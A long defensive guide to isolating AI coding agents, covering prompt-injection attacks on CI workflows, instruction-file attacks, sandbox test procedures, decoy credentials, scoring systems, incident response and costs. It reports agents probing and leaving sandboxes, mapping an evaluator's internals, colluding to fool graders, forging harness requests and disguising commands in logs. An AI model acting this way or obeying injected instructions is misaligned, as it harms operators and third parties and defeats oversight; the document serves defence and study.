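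RyotaK attacked the check that decides who may start Anthropic's CI agent. By default, the check allowed only people with write access to the repository. It made an exception for GitHub Apps (automated accounts), presumably because an administrator normally has to install them. But anyone can create an app and use it to open an issue on any public repository. The agent would then read the attacker's text in a job that held an OIDC request credential, which the attacker could exchange for a token that allowed changes to the code. The CI agent's own repository had a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered software that thousands of other repositories run. Anthropic fixed the check four days after RyotaK reported the flaw.

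RyotaK's second finding was a weakness in Anthropic's example workflow, which many projects had copied. It let anyone start an agent whose token could edit issues. An attacker who obtained that token could wait for a trusted person to ask Claude for help, then rewrite the person's issue before Claude read it. Checking who started a job doesn't prevent this attack if other people can still change what the agent reads. Anthropic now ignores text edited after the workflow starts.

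Microsoft found that Anthropic had applied its own sandbox to its agent's shell commands but not to the agent's file-reading tool. The sandbox contained no secrets, but the tool ran in the main process, where it could read the API key. UK AISI's documentation for Inspect warns about this problem. Microsoft reported it on April 29, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files by May 5.

Microsoft began this research after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories. In one, somebody used a fork of a large documentation project, apparently to test whether an agent would plant malicious code in a pull request. Microsoft recommends against workflows that, like Cline's, combine untrusted input, access to secrets and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

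*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 112,568 GitHub workflows and found that an outsider could use these weaknesses to hijack 4,174 of them, or 3.7%. The sample included workflows without agents, so the rate among those with agents must be higher. The researchers ran the attacks in private copies of the repositories with fake secrets, so the results don't show how much of value the real ones held.

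### Instruction files from strangers

Coding agents read project files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md` and treat them as the owner's guidance. On a CI runner, the checkout step copies in the pull request's version of these files, so a stranger can supply that guidance before anyone merges the pull request.

Isbarov and colleagues tested this with real workflows in temporary repositories. In one test, a pull request added security code with a subtle flaw, plus an instruction file telling the reviewer to ignore that kind of code. Claude missed the flaw, but caught it when the file was absent. This attack and another that stole a token both worked on seven of the nine models, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both. When the instructions were in the text of a pull request or issue, six of the nine models resisted every attack.

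Better models clearly help, but each attack was run only five times, and a model that resisted all five could still fail as often as 43% of the time. The two attacks on Claude Code also worked on GitLab and Hugging Face, so moving to another platform doesn't solve the problem.

The researchers then measured how well nine attacks and five ordinary reviews worked under different defenses.

| Defense | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary reviews that still worked (of 5) |
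|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Repository token not saved to disk | 6 | 5 |
| Fewer tools for the agent | 5 | 4 |
| Markdown files removed before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 2 | 4 |
| Only trusted authors can start the agent | 0 | 4 |
| All four | 0 | 3 |

The author rule stopped every attack in the test because they all came from outsiders. It also means outsiders get no automatic review, which defeats the purpose for some open-source projects. All nine attacks still worked when the agent could give advice but not merge anything, since a hijacked agent still writes a wrong review and a busy maintainer may believe it.

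### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has its own system for running agents in CI, called Agentic Workflows. *Under the hood* explains that GitHub designed it on the assumption that the agent will try to read secrets, misuse its connections and make unwanted changes.

The agent runs in a container on the runner's virtual machine and receives no secrets. A firewall in a second container limits which sites the agent can contact. An API proxy in a third container holds the model provider's key and adds it to the agent's requests, and a separate gateway does the same with the credentials for connected tools.

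The agent can read the repository but can't change it. If it fixes a failing test and asks to open a pull request, the system saves the request and the patch as an artifact and waits for the agent to exit. A fixed program then checks whether the workflow allows this kind of change, removes anything that looks like a secret and applies limits, such as three pull requests per run. The limits hold even if an injected instruction makes the agent ask for more.

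A second agent runs in a separate job without write access and looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it approves, another job opens the pull request with a token that allows little else. GitHub's *Security Architecture* says the second agent uses the same AI engine as the first, so text that tricks the first agent may also work on the second. Operators can, and probably should, add ordinary security scanners to this stage.

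Code in the agent's container can still use the model through the proxy, and GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to verify who is calling. The container also shares a kernel with the proxy, so a container escape could expose the model key. An escape wouldn't directly expose the tokens that can change the repository, because only the later jobs receive them.

GitHub acknowledges that keeping secrets from agents involves "a fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Coding work needs compilers, scripts and installed libraries, and rebuilding these inside the container would duplicate the runner's set-up and force the firewall to allow more sites. GitHub instead gives the agent mostly read-only access to the runner's own files and hides some of them behind empty folders. According to its documentation, the home and temporary folders are writable in this mode, so an operator should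 check that earlier steps in the job leave no credentials there.

### A safer pipeline

A team can use ordinary CI jobs to build much the same separation. Suppose a company publishes a Python library, and a stranger reports that one of the library's tests fails on February 29.

A maintainer reads the report and starts the agent by adding a label. The workflow gives the agent the text as it stood at that moment, so the stranger's later edits don't reach it. The agent's job has a read-only repository token that isn't saved to disk, a package mirror and a proxy for the model key, but no other credentials. Its instruction files come from the main branch. The agent corrects the code, runs `pytest` and saves a patch. A small separate job opens the pull request, handling the patch as text without running any of it.

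The second stage is a clean rebuild on a new runner. This job applies the patch to a fresh copy of the main branch and installs the exact library versions the project has recorded, checking each one's fingerprint. It loads nothing from a cache the agent could write to. It then runs the tests and security scanners, builds the package and records the package's fingerprint. The patch is still untrusted code, so this job has no access to secrets either.

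If the extra build takes six minutes and the team handles 20 agent patches a day, it uses two hours of machine time daily, which is minor compared with the incidents above.

A person then reads the change. Workflow files, build scripts, library versions and agent instructions deserve the most attention, because they affect later jobs as well as the product. The approval should apply to one exact version of the patch and lapse if the patch changes. If the main branch has changed in the meantime, the clean build has to run again.

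The deploy job starts only after the merge and a release approval. GitHub can hold back a job's secrets until someone on a named list approves the job. The OIDC rules at the package registry accept only this workflow on the main branch. The job runs no agent, installs no libraries and restores no cache. It downloads the package from the clean build, compares its fingerprint with the approved one and uploads the file. For JavaScript packages, GitHub also offers staged publishing on npm, which requires a further approval with a second login factor for each new version.

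Installing and building a package runs code from the project and all its libraries. Doing this in the deploy job saves a step, but it means that code runs in the same job as the publishing credential.

### When a separation is missing

| Shortcut | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The agent's job holds a secret | A comment from a stranger gets the agent to post the secret, as in Comment and Control |
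| The agent's job can change the repository | One successful injection puts malicious code in the project, as Flatt Security showed was possible |
| The agent's job and the release job share a writable cache | Altered libraries run beside the publishing token, as at Cline |
| The company releases the package that the agent's job built | The source code looks clean to a reviewer, but the package contains something else |
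| A later script inserts the agent's answer into a command | An attacker who controls the answer can run commands in a job with more rights |
| A review agent's approval is enough to merge | An instruction file hides a flaw from the reviewer, as in GitInject |
| The deploy job installs libraries | One compromised library can publish in the company's name |

The risk of inserting an agent's answer into a script is easy to miss because the agent may have no tools. For example, an agent might read an issue and only suggest a label, but if a later script pastes that label into a shell command, the agent's text becomes part of a program. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), which examines 1,033 AI-assisted actions, treats this as one of two basic patterns of attack. The script should accept only labels from a fixed list.

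Separate jobs also need separate permissions. In GitHub Actions, a team can set a token's permissions once for a whole workflow, and every job gets them unless its own settings say otherwise. The agent's job can therefore have the deploy job's permissions even when the two jobs are separate.

### After the merge

Once a person merges the patch, the project's tools treat it like any other code. The next build runs it on a runner, the deploy job publishes it, and customers run it with their own permissions. The reviewer's approval covers all of these steps, so a malicious line the reviewer missed can reach customers. OIDC publishing doesn't prevent this, because a malicious package can have valid proof of origin, as TanStack's did in May.

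A merged instruction file can do damage for longer, because every later agent reads it as the owner's guidance. Isbarov and colleagues found that a rule limiting who can start the agent doesn't affect files already in the project, so such a rule no longer helps. Teams can require a second reviewer for these files and for workflow files, which could otherwise give the next agent's job new permissions.

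The company can also limit how far a bad release spreads. If it runs the software on its own 2,000 servers, it can update 20 first and watch them for a day, with the previous version ready to restore. This works well for ordinary mistakes but less well against code that waits before it acts, as the npm malware of February 2026 did. The service's production credentials should therefore be as limited as the agent's were, so that malicious code that passes every check still can't reach much.

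## Testing whether the isolation holds

A sandbox can lose its protection without anyone noticing. Docker's block on ICMP messages disappeared when its service restarted, and some of Anthropic's hacking tests had internet access despite being described as offline in their instructions. An operator can catch such gaps by trying forbidden actions from inside the sandbox, before the first real run and again after every change. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists the weaknesses that the company's attack team found most often in six months of testing agents. An operator can check for two of them, unrestricted outbound connections and secrets in plain text, in minutes.

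### A test procedure

The operator starts a disposable sandbox with the same settings as the real one but no real credentials. The test also needs harmless targets that the operator controls: a marker file in a forbidden folder, a small server on the private network, a public test domain with its own server, and a second sandbox. A script in the first sandbox then makes these attempts.

| Attempt | Expected result |
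|---|---|
| Open the marker file | The file is missing or the sandbox refuses access |
| Write outside the project folder, then to a Git hook and an agent's settings file inside it | Every write fails |
| List the names of environment variables, without their values | No production credential appears |
| Contact the private test server | No connection |
| Contact the metadata service's base address | No connection |
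| Contact the second sandbox, and look for a file it left on the package mirror | No connection and no file |
| Request an unlisted website by name, then by numerical address | Both requests fail |
| Look up a name in the test domain | The domain's name server receives nothing |
| Send UDP and ICMP messages to the public test server | The server receives nothing |
| Upload a file to an allowed service with another account's key | The proxy refuses the upload |
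| Use a decoy credential, from outside if the network rules block it | An alarm reaches the person on duty |
| Install an approved package, run `pytest` and save a patch | Everything works |

Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* advises requesting only the metadata service's base address, never the paths that return credentials. Aident sells a service that keeps credentials out of sandboxes, but its network tests don't depend on that product.

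A failed connection can mean that a rule works or that the sandbox's network is broken. The last row helps the operator tell which, because the network is working if an approved package installs in the same sandbox. The operator should also contact each target from a machine that is allowed to reach it, in case the target was down. A name lookup that returns an error may already have carried data out, so only the receiving server's records can confirm that the lookup was blocked.

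The operator also has to test what happens when the sandbox can't start. Convective's *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?* warns that some tools then run the code without one. GitHub's Copilot app, which gained a local sandbox in September 2026, stops with an error instead. The operator can find out what a tool does by starting the agent on a spare machine that lacks a feature the sandbox needs.

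A mistake in a settings file can have the same effect as having no rules. GitHub released a checker for Copilot's company-wide settings because badly formed files could stop policies from applying. Even a valid file may not have loaded, so the operator should start a new session and check which rules are active.

Aident recommends repeating the tests after any change to the base image, sandbox software, proxy, network rules or credential service. Docker's ICMP flaw is a reason to add restarts to that list. Running the tests daily would also catch changes that nobody recorded.

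A script is better for testing isolation than an agent told to break the rules, because the agent might decline and leave the boundary untested. ControlPlane's *sandbox-probe* describes a free tool that reports what it can reach from inside a sandbox. If the sandbox is built into a coding agent, the agent has to start the tool, and ControlPlane says the tool doesn't yet protect against an agent that rewrites the report.

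### What a sandboxed agent learned about AISI

A script tests only what its author thought of. In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* described a more open-ended test. The institute ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox that could connect only to internal proxies for language models. Staff told the agent to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. After each round, they closed the leaks they had seen, and the agent usually found another way to get the same information.

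*How OpenClaw Escaped Its Sandbox Without Escaping* (Pignati, 2026), a post for the security company NeuralTrust, describes the settings involved. The sandbox was a container on a Kubernetes cluster in Amazon's cloud. Its DNS settings included the name of its namespace, which came from the operator's username, and the agent inferred the operator's full name from it. The agent's own settings files held the proxies' addresses and encoded references to credentials. The agent decoded the references and worked out how AISI stored its keys and routed requests to models. The keys were short-lived and had narrow permissions.

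AISI replaced the DNS entries with generic ones and added a proxy that supplied the real credentials. The agent then looked up the IP addresses of services with open connections, contacted them directly and read the institute's name in their security certificates. AISI then added firewall rules that forced all the agent's traffic through the proxy.

The permitted traffic still leaked information. The agent requested a list of available models from a model provider's API and received the names of over a thousand customized models. The names described experiments, so the agent could reconstruct what AISI had studied and in what order. AISI then limited the proxy to requests that generate text.

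OpenClaw did all this without exploiting a software flaw or leaving its container. The procedure above would have detected the direct connections, but not the revealing names. Operators can easily avoid such names by assigning random ones to namespaces, machines and accounts. Hardware details are harder to hide, and they were enough to identify the cloud provider. AISI also cautions that an agent may recognize a test by how empty the environment is, which matters more to a company that evaluates models. For a company that writes software, the bigger risk is that a hijacked agent sends an employee's name and internal addresses to an attacker, who could use them in a convincing phishing message.

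AISI asked its agent to investigate, so the study doesn't show how often agents look around unasked. Anthropic's Siren test, published on November 24, 2026, gives some idea. Anthropic gave Claude routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful left outside. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), recent Claude models looked outside, or tried to reach what was there, in 21 to 32% of scenarios. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that these models misused what they found in 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for the older Claude Mythos 5.

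Describing the sandbox and its rules in the agent's instructions cut the rate at which the recent models went outside it to about 2% or less. This is worth doing because it takes only a few sentences, but Mythos 5 still went outside the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios. In 43 to 67% of scenarios, the recent models also mentioned that they might be in a test, so they may behave differently in real work.

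### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a honeytoken or canary token, looks real but gives access to nothing, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. For example, an operator can leave a decoy Amazon key in a file that no legitimate program needs. If someone tries the key on Amazon's services, the operator gets a message that includes the time and source address. *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends Canarytokens, a free service from Thinkst that issues decoy keys, documents, web links and server names.

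A decoy key sets off an alarm when it is used, but not when it is copied. If the sandbox can't contact Amazon, an alarm therefore means that the key has left the sandbox. Putting a different decoy in each place, such as the sandbox, the host's home folder and the package mirror, can help the operator locate a leak. An alarm from the host's decoy would suggest that code had crossed the isolation boundary, while one from the mirror's decoy would point to that shared service.

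Decoy links in documentation cause many false alarms, because people click on them and CI runners and search tools fetch them automatically. A decoy key in a spare profile marked as a backup causes fewer. That profile shouldn't be the default, or the project's own tests may use the key.

In *Lessons from a security incident*, Grafana Labs, a monitoring software company, describes how a decoy's alarm led its staff to a misconfigured GitHub workflow that had exposed CI credentials. The company then traced the activity, replaced its tokens and found no effect on customers. Its decoy alarms go to a team chat and the security staff on call, then to managers, according to its *Canary tokens*.

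There is also some evidence that decoys catch AI agents. The security company Tracebit built an imitation of a corporate Amazon account with ten possible attack routes and had agents running on five models attack it. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026) reports that the decoys raised alarms in all cases. When Tracebit added text to a decoy to trigger the models' safety refusals, the share of runs in which an agent completed at least one attack fell from 91% to 15%.

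Tracebit, which sells decoys, told its agents to explore the account. A coding agent that strays only a little might never touch a decoy. Tracebit hasn't tested models with their safety training removed. Text that makes an agent refuse could interrupt legitimate work too, so it belongs only where the agent should never look.

An alarm is more useful if it also stops the run, because a person may take many minutes to respond, long enough for a thief to use a stolen key. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines decoys with hooks in inference, the process of running the model, to stop agents that exceed their task or leave their sandbox. An operator without access to the model can have the alarm pause the sandbox instead. A false alarm then interrupts only one run.

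Decoys can also be plain text. After an Anthropic employee posted a working malicious prompt in the company's Slack, a colleague realized that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a unique string to the discussion so that staff would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

The absence of an alarm doesn't prove safety, because code may steal data without trying any keys, and researchers have published ways to recognize decoys from Thinkst's hosted service. A company that expects skilled attackers can run the software on its own servers.

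### The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy

Tests show whether one sandbox works as its operator intended. To compare products, an operator can use the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, the scoring system that Coder's chief executive applied to OpenAI's sandbox. It divides protection into seven layers and gives each a strength from 0 to 4:

- 0 means there is no enforcement.
- 1 means the code can get around the control, for example by ignoring a proxy setting.
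- 2 means a separate program enforces the control. The code can't bypass it from inside, but the operator can change it.
- 3 means the kernel enforces the control and nobody can weaken it during the session.
- 4 means hardware enforces the separation, or the thing at risk isn't in the sandbox at all.

A second score, for granularity, measures how finely the operator can adjust each layer. The strength scores below come from *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a post by georgebuilds, who created the system. E2B is the Firecracker sandbox service mentioned earlier, and Warden is a separate tool for enforcing policies. The combined column takes the higher score at each layer.

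| Layer | Question | E2B | E2B with Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute isolation | What separates the code from the host? | 4 | 4 |
| 2. Resource limits | Can the code use up the processor, memory or disk? | 4 | 4 |
| 3. Filesystem boundary | What can it read, write and delete? | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Network boundary | What can it contact? | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Credential management | Can it see or copy secrets? | 1 | 2 |
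| 6. Action governance | Can it carry out destructive operations? | Not covered | 2 |
| 7. Observability and audit | Can the operator see what it did? | 1 | 2 |

E2B scores 1 for credentials because secrets are environment variables that the agent can read. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* then uses these scores to rate protection against seven threats. Data theft, for example, counts as addressed if layers 3, 4 and 5 all score at least 2. E2B has 4, 2 and 1, so its protection is partial. Under the full set of rules, E2B fully addresses three of the seven threats on its own and all seven with Warden.

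That result is weaker than it sounds because the combination's network boundary still scores 2, the same as the boundary OpenAI's agents got through. Taking the higher score at each layer also assumes that the two products work together, and a policy tool has no effect on traffic that doesn't pass through it.

The scores rate a type of mechanism, not whether a product implements it correctly. A credential proxy outside the sandbox scores a 4 because the key never enters the sandbox. Docker's proxy worked this way, but the flaw patched in November could still send the key to an attacker's server. The layers also don't cover services that several runs share, so a sandbox could score well while using the same package mirror as a hostile run.

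Scorers can also disagree. Under the scoring rules, a control with an escape hatch can score at most 1. Claude Code's published score for compute isolation is 3, even though it can run a command outside its sandbox when the user approves.

TechRadar's article points out two more gaps in the scoring system. The system gives no credit for responding quickly after the isolation fails, and its last layer measures whether logs exist, not how soon a person notices a problem in them. The article also notes that nearly all the published scores are based on documentation rather than tests.

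The project supplies a test program, ast-probe, that runs inside a sandbox and calculates scores from what it finds. It can misidentify some virtual machines as unprotected computers, and it can't detect monitoring on the host. Comparing scores from before and after an update is probably more useful than looking at one set alone, because a sudden drop suggests that a setting has changed.

### Signs of failure

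Once real work begins, the operator has to watch for signs that the isolation has failed or that code is testing it. One of the clearest signs is a port scan, in which a program tries to contact many of a machine's numbered network entry points to see which ones respond.

| Sign | Possible harmless cause | When to stop the run |
|---|---|---|
| Denied connections | A program checks for updates | The code tries private addresses, or a new route after each refusal |
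| Port scan | Rare in coding work | Immediately |
| Unexpected files on a shared service | An upload failed halfway | Other runs read the files, or the names look like messages |
| Use of a decoy | A security scanner tried it | Immediately, then check whether a scanner was responsible |
| Repeated checks of system details or timing | A build tool identifies the processor | The checks continue after the build has started |
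| Missing logs | The logging service has failed | The sandbox is still running without them |

*Evasive Intelligence* (2026), a paper on what AI evaluators can learn from malware analysis, supports the fifth row. It recommends treating repeated probing of the environment as a risk signal and limiting how often an agent can do it. The operator should decide in advance which signs are reason to stop a run, because each can seem harmless at the time, as the early warnings did to OpenAI's staff.

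### Logs outside the sandbox

Code that gains root in a sandbox can edit or delete any log stored there, and deleting a disposable sandbox also deletes its logs. The sandbox should therefore send each record to another machine as it happens, using a credential that can add records but can't read or remove them. The most reliable records come from programs that the code can't control, such as the network proxy and the credential proxy. GitHub's Agentic Workflows runs these proxies in separate containers, which are natural places to keep logs.

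Each entry in the proxy log should give the time, the run, the destination, the operation and the result. Logs from inside the sandbox are useful because they show which command led to a connection. If the proxy recorded an upload that no command in the sandbox log explains, someone may have altered the sandbox log.

Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to monitor programs and files for signs of an attack. This software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine because, as Anthropic explains, everything there looked like one process from the host.

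Exporting logs afterwards may not be enough for companies whose compliance rules require them to see activity on every computer. Anthropic advises anyone building a similar product to plan early for this objection.

A container or a sandbox built from operating-system rules avoids much of this problem, because its processes run on the host's kernel, where security software can usually see them. That visibility doesn't justify a weaker boundary when the code is untrusted. A company can instead keep the virtual machine, log traffic at the proxy and stream command records to its security team. It could also install security software inside the virtual machine, although code with root there might turn it off.

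Even good logs can fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic notes that when planted text gets an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. This is another reason to restrict which accounts and operations the agent can use, as well as which destinations it can reach.

### Responding to a failure

The first step is to stop the affected run and any others that share a mirror, host or credential with it. The operator should pause each sandbox and cut off its network rather than delete the sandbox, which would destroy evidence. In AISI's July 2026 incident, for example, a general security monitor flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, on the morning of July 28. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found malicious code that it had proposed to a real project. They stopped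 all related tests and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

But the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25, up to three days before the fast response. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch this test as it ran, and is now adding monitoring that can block actions immediately.

Next, the operator revokes every credential the code could have reached, even without evidence of theft. The list made before choosing a sandbox helps here, because a single missed credential can still let an attacker in. After the TanStack attack of May 2026, Grafana Labs replaced many GitHub tokens but missed one, which attackers used to enter its repositories, according to teiss' *Grafana says missed GitHub token enabled repository breach*. Staff had also wrongly believed that one compromised workflow was unaffected.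 Grafana Labs (2026) says the attackers downloaded its code and demanded a ransom but didn't reach customers' production systems. For each credential, the operator should end open sessions and confirm that the service now rejects the old key.

The third step is to preserve evidence by copying each paused sandbox's disk and memory, the proxy logs, the agent's full transcript and the contents of any shared service before automatic cleanup deletes them. The copies may contain live secrets, so they need to be encrypted and accessible to only a few people.

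During the investigation, an operator who has a copy of the clean sandbox can compare the affected disk with it and look only at what changed. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, used a similar method. It saved an image of a virtual machine's disk after each action and compared it with the previous image to find the traces that each action left. Checking the transcripts may require both software and people. AISI checked all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert review, and found cases beyond the one that had raised the alarm.

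Finally, the operator rebuilds the sandbox and any affected shared service from images made before the incident, instead of trying to clean the affected systems. Rebuilding isn't enough if the original route stays open, as OpenAI found when agents got through its new package mirror in less than two days. The operator should close that route, add a check for it to the test script and run the whole script before work resumes. If the code reached anyone else's systems, the operator should tell the owners as soon as possible so they can look for damage too.

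## Four set-ups compared

The four operators below all run coding agents. Their set-ups differ mainly because of which credentials the work needs and who else an escape could harm.

| | Lone developer | Ten-person team | Company with 1,000 customers | Hacking laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-tenants | The developer's other programs and agents | Colleagues, their CI jobs, and anyone who can open an issue | Every other customer | Every other run of the test |
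| Credentials the code can use | A key to a test project, and one repository through a proxy | A read-only repository token | One customer's repository, through a proxy | None |
| Boundary | A local microVM | A new virtual machine for each CI job | A microVM for each session | A virtual machine for each run, on hosts used for nothing else |
| Network rule | Package registries, the repository, the model provider and the test project | A package mirror and a proxy for the model | A mirror, the customer's repository, and sites the customer adds | No network |
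| Lifetime | One task | One job | One session | One run |
| Remaining risk | The developer runs a harmful patch on the laptop | A reviewer approves a harmful patch | One flaw exposes many customers | The model finds an unknown flaw in the boundary |

### A lone developer with one cloud account

Suppose a freelancer keeps a live website, its database, the backups and a test copy in one cloud account, and their laptop is logged in as the account's owner. Any code that can use that login can delete everything, including the backups. The freelancer should fix this before choosing a sandbox.

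Large cloud providers let a developer create a separate project or account for testing. The test copy goes there, and the agent gets a key that works only in that project or account and expires within hours. The backups go to another account whose login isn't on the laptop. The developer should also set a low quota on the test project, because a cloud budget alert usually sends an email without stopping the spending.

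If the agent can't access the owner's login and the developer also blocks it from reading other credentials, its built-in sandbox would handle most accidents. A local microVM is a better default because it starts without the developer's files, so nobody has to remember which ones to block. When Docker launched its microVM sandboxes, it argued that operating-system sandboxes interrupt work and vary between platforms. Docker was promoting its own product, but Codex did need a different sandbox design for Windows.

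A cloud provider often uses the same web address for every customer, so a network rule that lists allowed domains can't separate the test project from the live site, or from an attacker's account. The key's permissions protect the live site. To stop uploads to an attacker's account, the developer needs a proxy that checks which account each request uses.

### A ten-person team whose CI deploys to production

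This team's most valuable credential is the one its CI system uses to change the live service. The agent and the deployment therefore need separate jobs with separate permissions. A hosted runner is already a new virtual machine, so the team would gain little from a stronger boundary and should work on permissions instead.

The team also has to protect its administrators' laptops. In a team of ten, perhaps three people can edit the CI workflows, approve a release and sign in to the cloud account. If an agent on one of their laptops can use those logins, malicious code can rewrite the workflow and remove the separation between jobs. These three should use a separate account for administration, and a second person should approve every workflow change.

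Most of the cost is staff time. If agents produce 20 patches a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviews take five hours a day, or half an hour per person on a team of ten. A team that can't spare that time should run fewer agents, because a patch approved in a hurry goes straight to production.

### A company running agents for 1,000 customers

Platforms such as E2B and Amazon's AgentCore give each agent its own kernel because one host serves many customers, according to *Tide* (2026), a paper on memory use in agents' microVMs.

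The company's own credentials, such as those for billing and administration, should not be on the hosts that run customers' code. Customers will ask for wider network access, since their projects use many different services. The company can let customers add public destinations for their own sessions while blocking private addresses for everyone.

The company can also limit how many customers one escape affects by dividing them among groups of hosts that share no credentials or supporting services. With 1,000 customers split among ten groups, an escape should reach about 100 of them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, which separates users to contain kernel faults and accepts that each server then holds fewer sandboxes.

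### What the company would pay

Suppose 1,000 customers each start ten runs a day, each lasting ten minutes. That makes 10,000 runs and 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 sandbox-hours, a day. Ten minutes is a reasonable figure because *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about eight minutes across 144 runs of Claude Code on programming tasks.

Superagent's *10 AI Code Sandboxes Compared* lists prices checked on December 3, 2026, for one virtual processor (vCPU) and 2 GiB of memory. E2B charges $0.0504 an hour for the vCPU and $0.0162 for each GiB, for a total of $0.0828. Modal, which runs containers on a gVisor-based system, costs $0.1190 an hour if the processor is busy throughout. AWS's *Amazon ECS Pricing* gives rates for Fargate, a container service in which customers' tasks don't share a kernel.

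| Service | Boundary | One hour | One ten-minute run | 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | MicroVM | $0.0828 | $0.0138 | $138 |
| Modal, processor always busy | gVisor container | $0.1190 | $0.0198 | $198 |
| Modal, typical coding agent | gVisor container | $0.03–0.05 | $0.005–0.008 | $50–80 |
| AWS Fargate | Container with its own kernel | $0.0494 | $0.0082 | $82 |

The two rows for Modal differ because coding agents leave the processor idle most of the time. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, average use was at most about 13% of one core. Modal charges for actual use, with a minimum of an eighth of a core, while E2B charges for what the customer reserves. The billing rule therefore affects the price more than the boundary does. The lower estimate for Modal assumes an agent uses half a GiB of memory on average.

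The price also depends on how much memory is reserved for each run. Zheng and colleagues' agents needed about 185 MB between commands, but the heaviest tasks briefly used 4 GB. Reserving 4 GiB for every run would raise E2B's daily price to $192.

On average, 69 sandboxes would be running at once. If the peak is four times that, the company would need about 280. E2B's $150 monthly plan includes 100, so the company would probably need the enterprise plan, which includes 500 and starts at a $2,000 monthly commitment. The company's usage, about $4,140 a month, exceeds that commitment.

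None of these services offers an ordinary container on a shared kernel at the listed price, so to compare containers with microVMs, the company would have to consider running its own servers. Huang and colleagues report that one DeepSeek server, with roughly 1.5 TB of memory, ran stably with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs. One such server could hold the company's 280 sandboxes as either containers or microVMs, even with 4 GB reserved for each, though the company would want a second server in case the first failed. At 100 times the volume, it would need about nine servers for containers or 35 for microVMs.

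Lighter work needs far less memory. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) measured a peak of about 200 MB per container across a range of general tasks, so 280 containers would need about 56 GB. The company should measure its own jobs before buying anything.

Starting the sandboxes costs very little. At the rates measured earlier, starting 10,000 Firecracker machines a day from scratch takes 2.9 hours of machine time, which costs about 24 cents at E2B's price. Restoring them from snapshots would cost less than two cents. Sivaraman and colleagues measured a 17.4-second start when a large software image had to be downloaded, and doing that for every run would take 48 hours of machine time and cost $4.

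Containers can also start slowly. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, start-up took 31 to 48% of each task's time, even with the images already downloaded. Most of that delay came from Podman changing file ownership in multi-gigabyte images to suit a user namespace.

If customers leave each ten-minute session open and idle for the rest of an hour, the E2B bill rises from $138 to $828 a day. E2B doesn't charge for paused sandboxes, so the company should pause or delete each one soon after the agent finishes. The company also needs a time limit for unusually long sessions. At DeepSeek, the median microVM lasted 15.5 minutes, but 1% lasted more than three hours.

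The largest price gap in favor of containers is between E2B and the low estimate for Modal, about $88 a day or $32,000 a year. To use invented rates, if one run in 1,000 did harm (3,650 a year), and one in 1,000 of those escaped from gVisor but only one in 10,000 escaped from a microVM, microVMs would prevent about 3.3 escapes a year. They would be worth the extra money if an escape cost more than about $10,000. An escape that exposed 100 customers' source code would almost certainly cost more than that.

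### A laboratory testing models that can hack

In the laboratory, the agents sharing the system are copies of the same model, all trying to pass the same test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how far such agents can cooperate. In the OpenAI incident, about 1,200 supposedly separate agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the package mirror, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program.

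The laboratory should install all software beforehand and give the sandbox no network connection, because even a package mirror can spoil the test. At DeepSeek, agents used a Go package mirror to download code from GitHub, and installed newer releases of packages to look for the answer. If a test needs a network, the laboratory can simulate one with other virtual machines on the same sealed hosts.

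If an agent's task is to attack a system, that system needs its own virtual machine. In one DeepSeek test, an agent ran attack commands in its own container instead of sending them to the target, and crashed the kernel it was using.

The harness calls the model from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no network access for those calls. But a small program inside the sandbox usually carries out the harness's commands, and that program is open to attack. DeepSeek's agents tried to send forged requests to this program, searched its logs for answers and tried to replace the shell it used. The harness should treat everything it receives from the sandbox as untrusted.

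An agent running in a virtual machine may be able to tamper with the record of what it did there. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors. A laboratory doesn't have to rely on either finding if the host also records the virtual machine's activity.

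After each run, the laboratory keeps the transcript and the score and deletes the machine. A model that can find new flaws might still find one in the virtualization software. The hosts should therefore hold nothing of value and have no connection to the laboratory's other systems, and somebody has to be on duty who can stop the test.

### Why Anthropic built three different sandboxes

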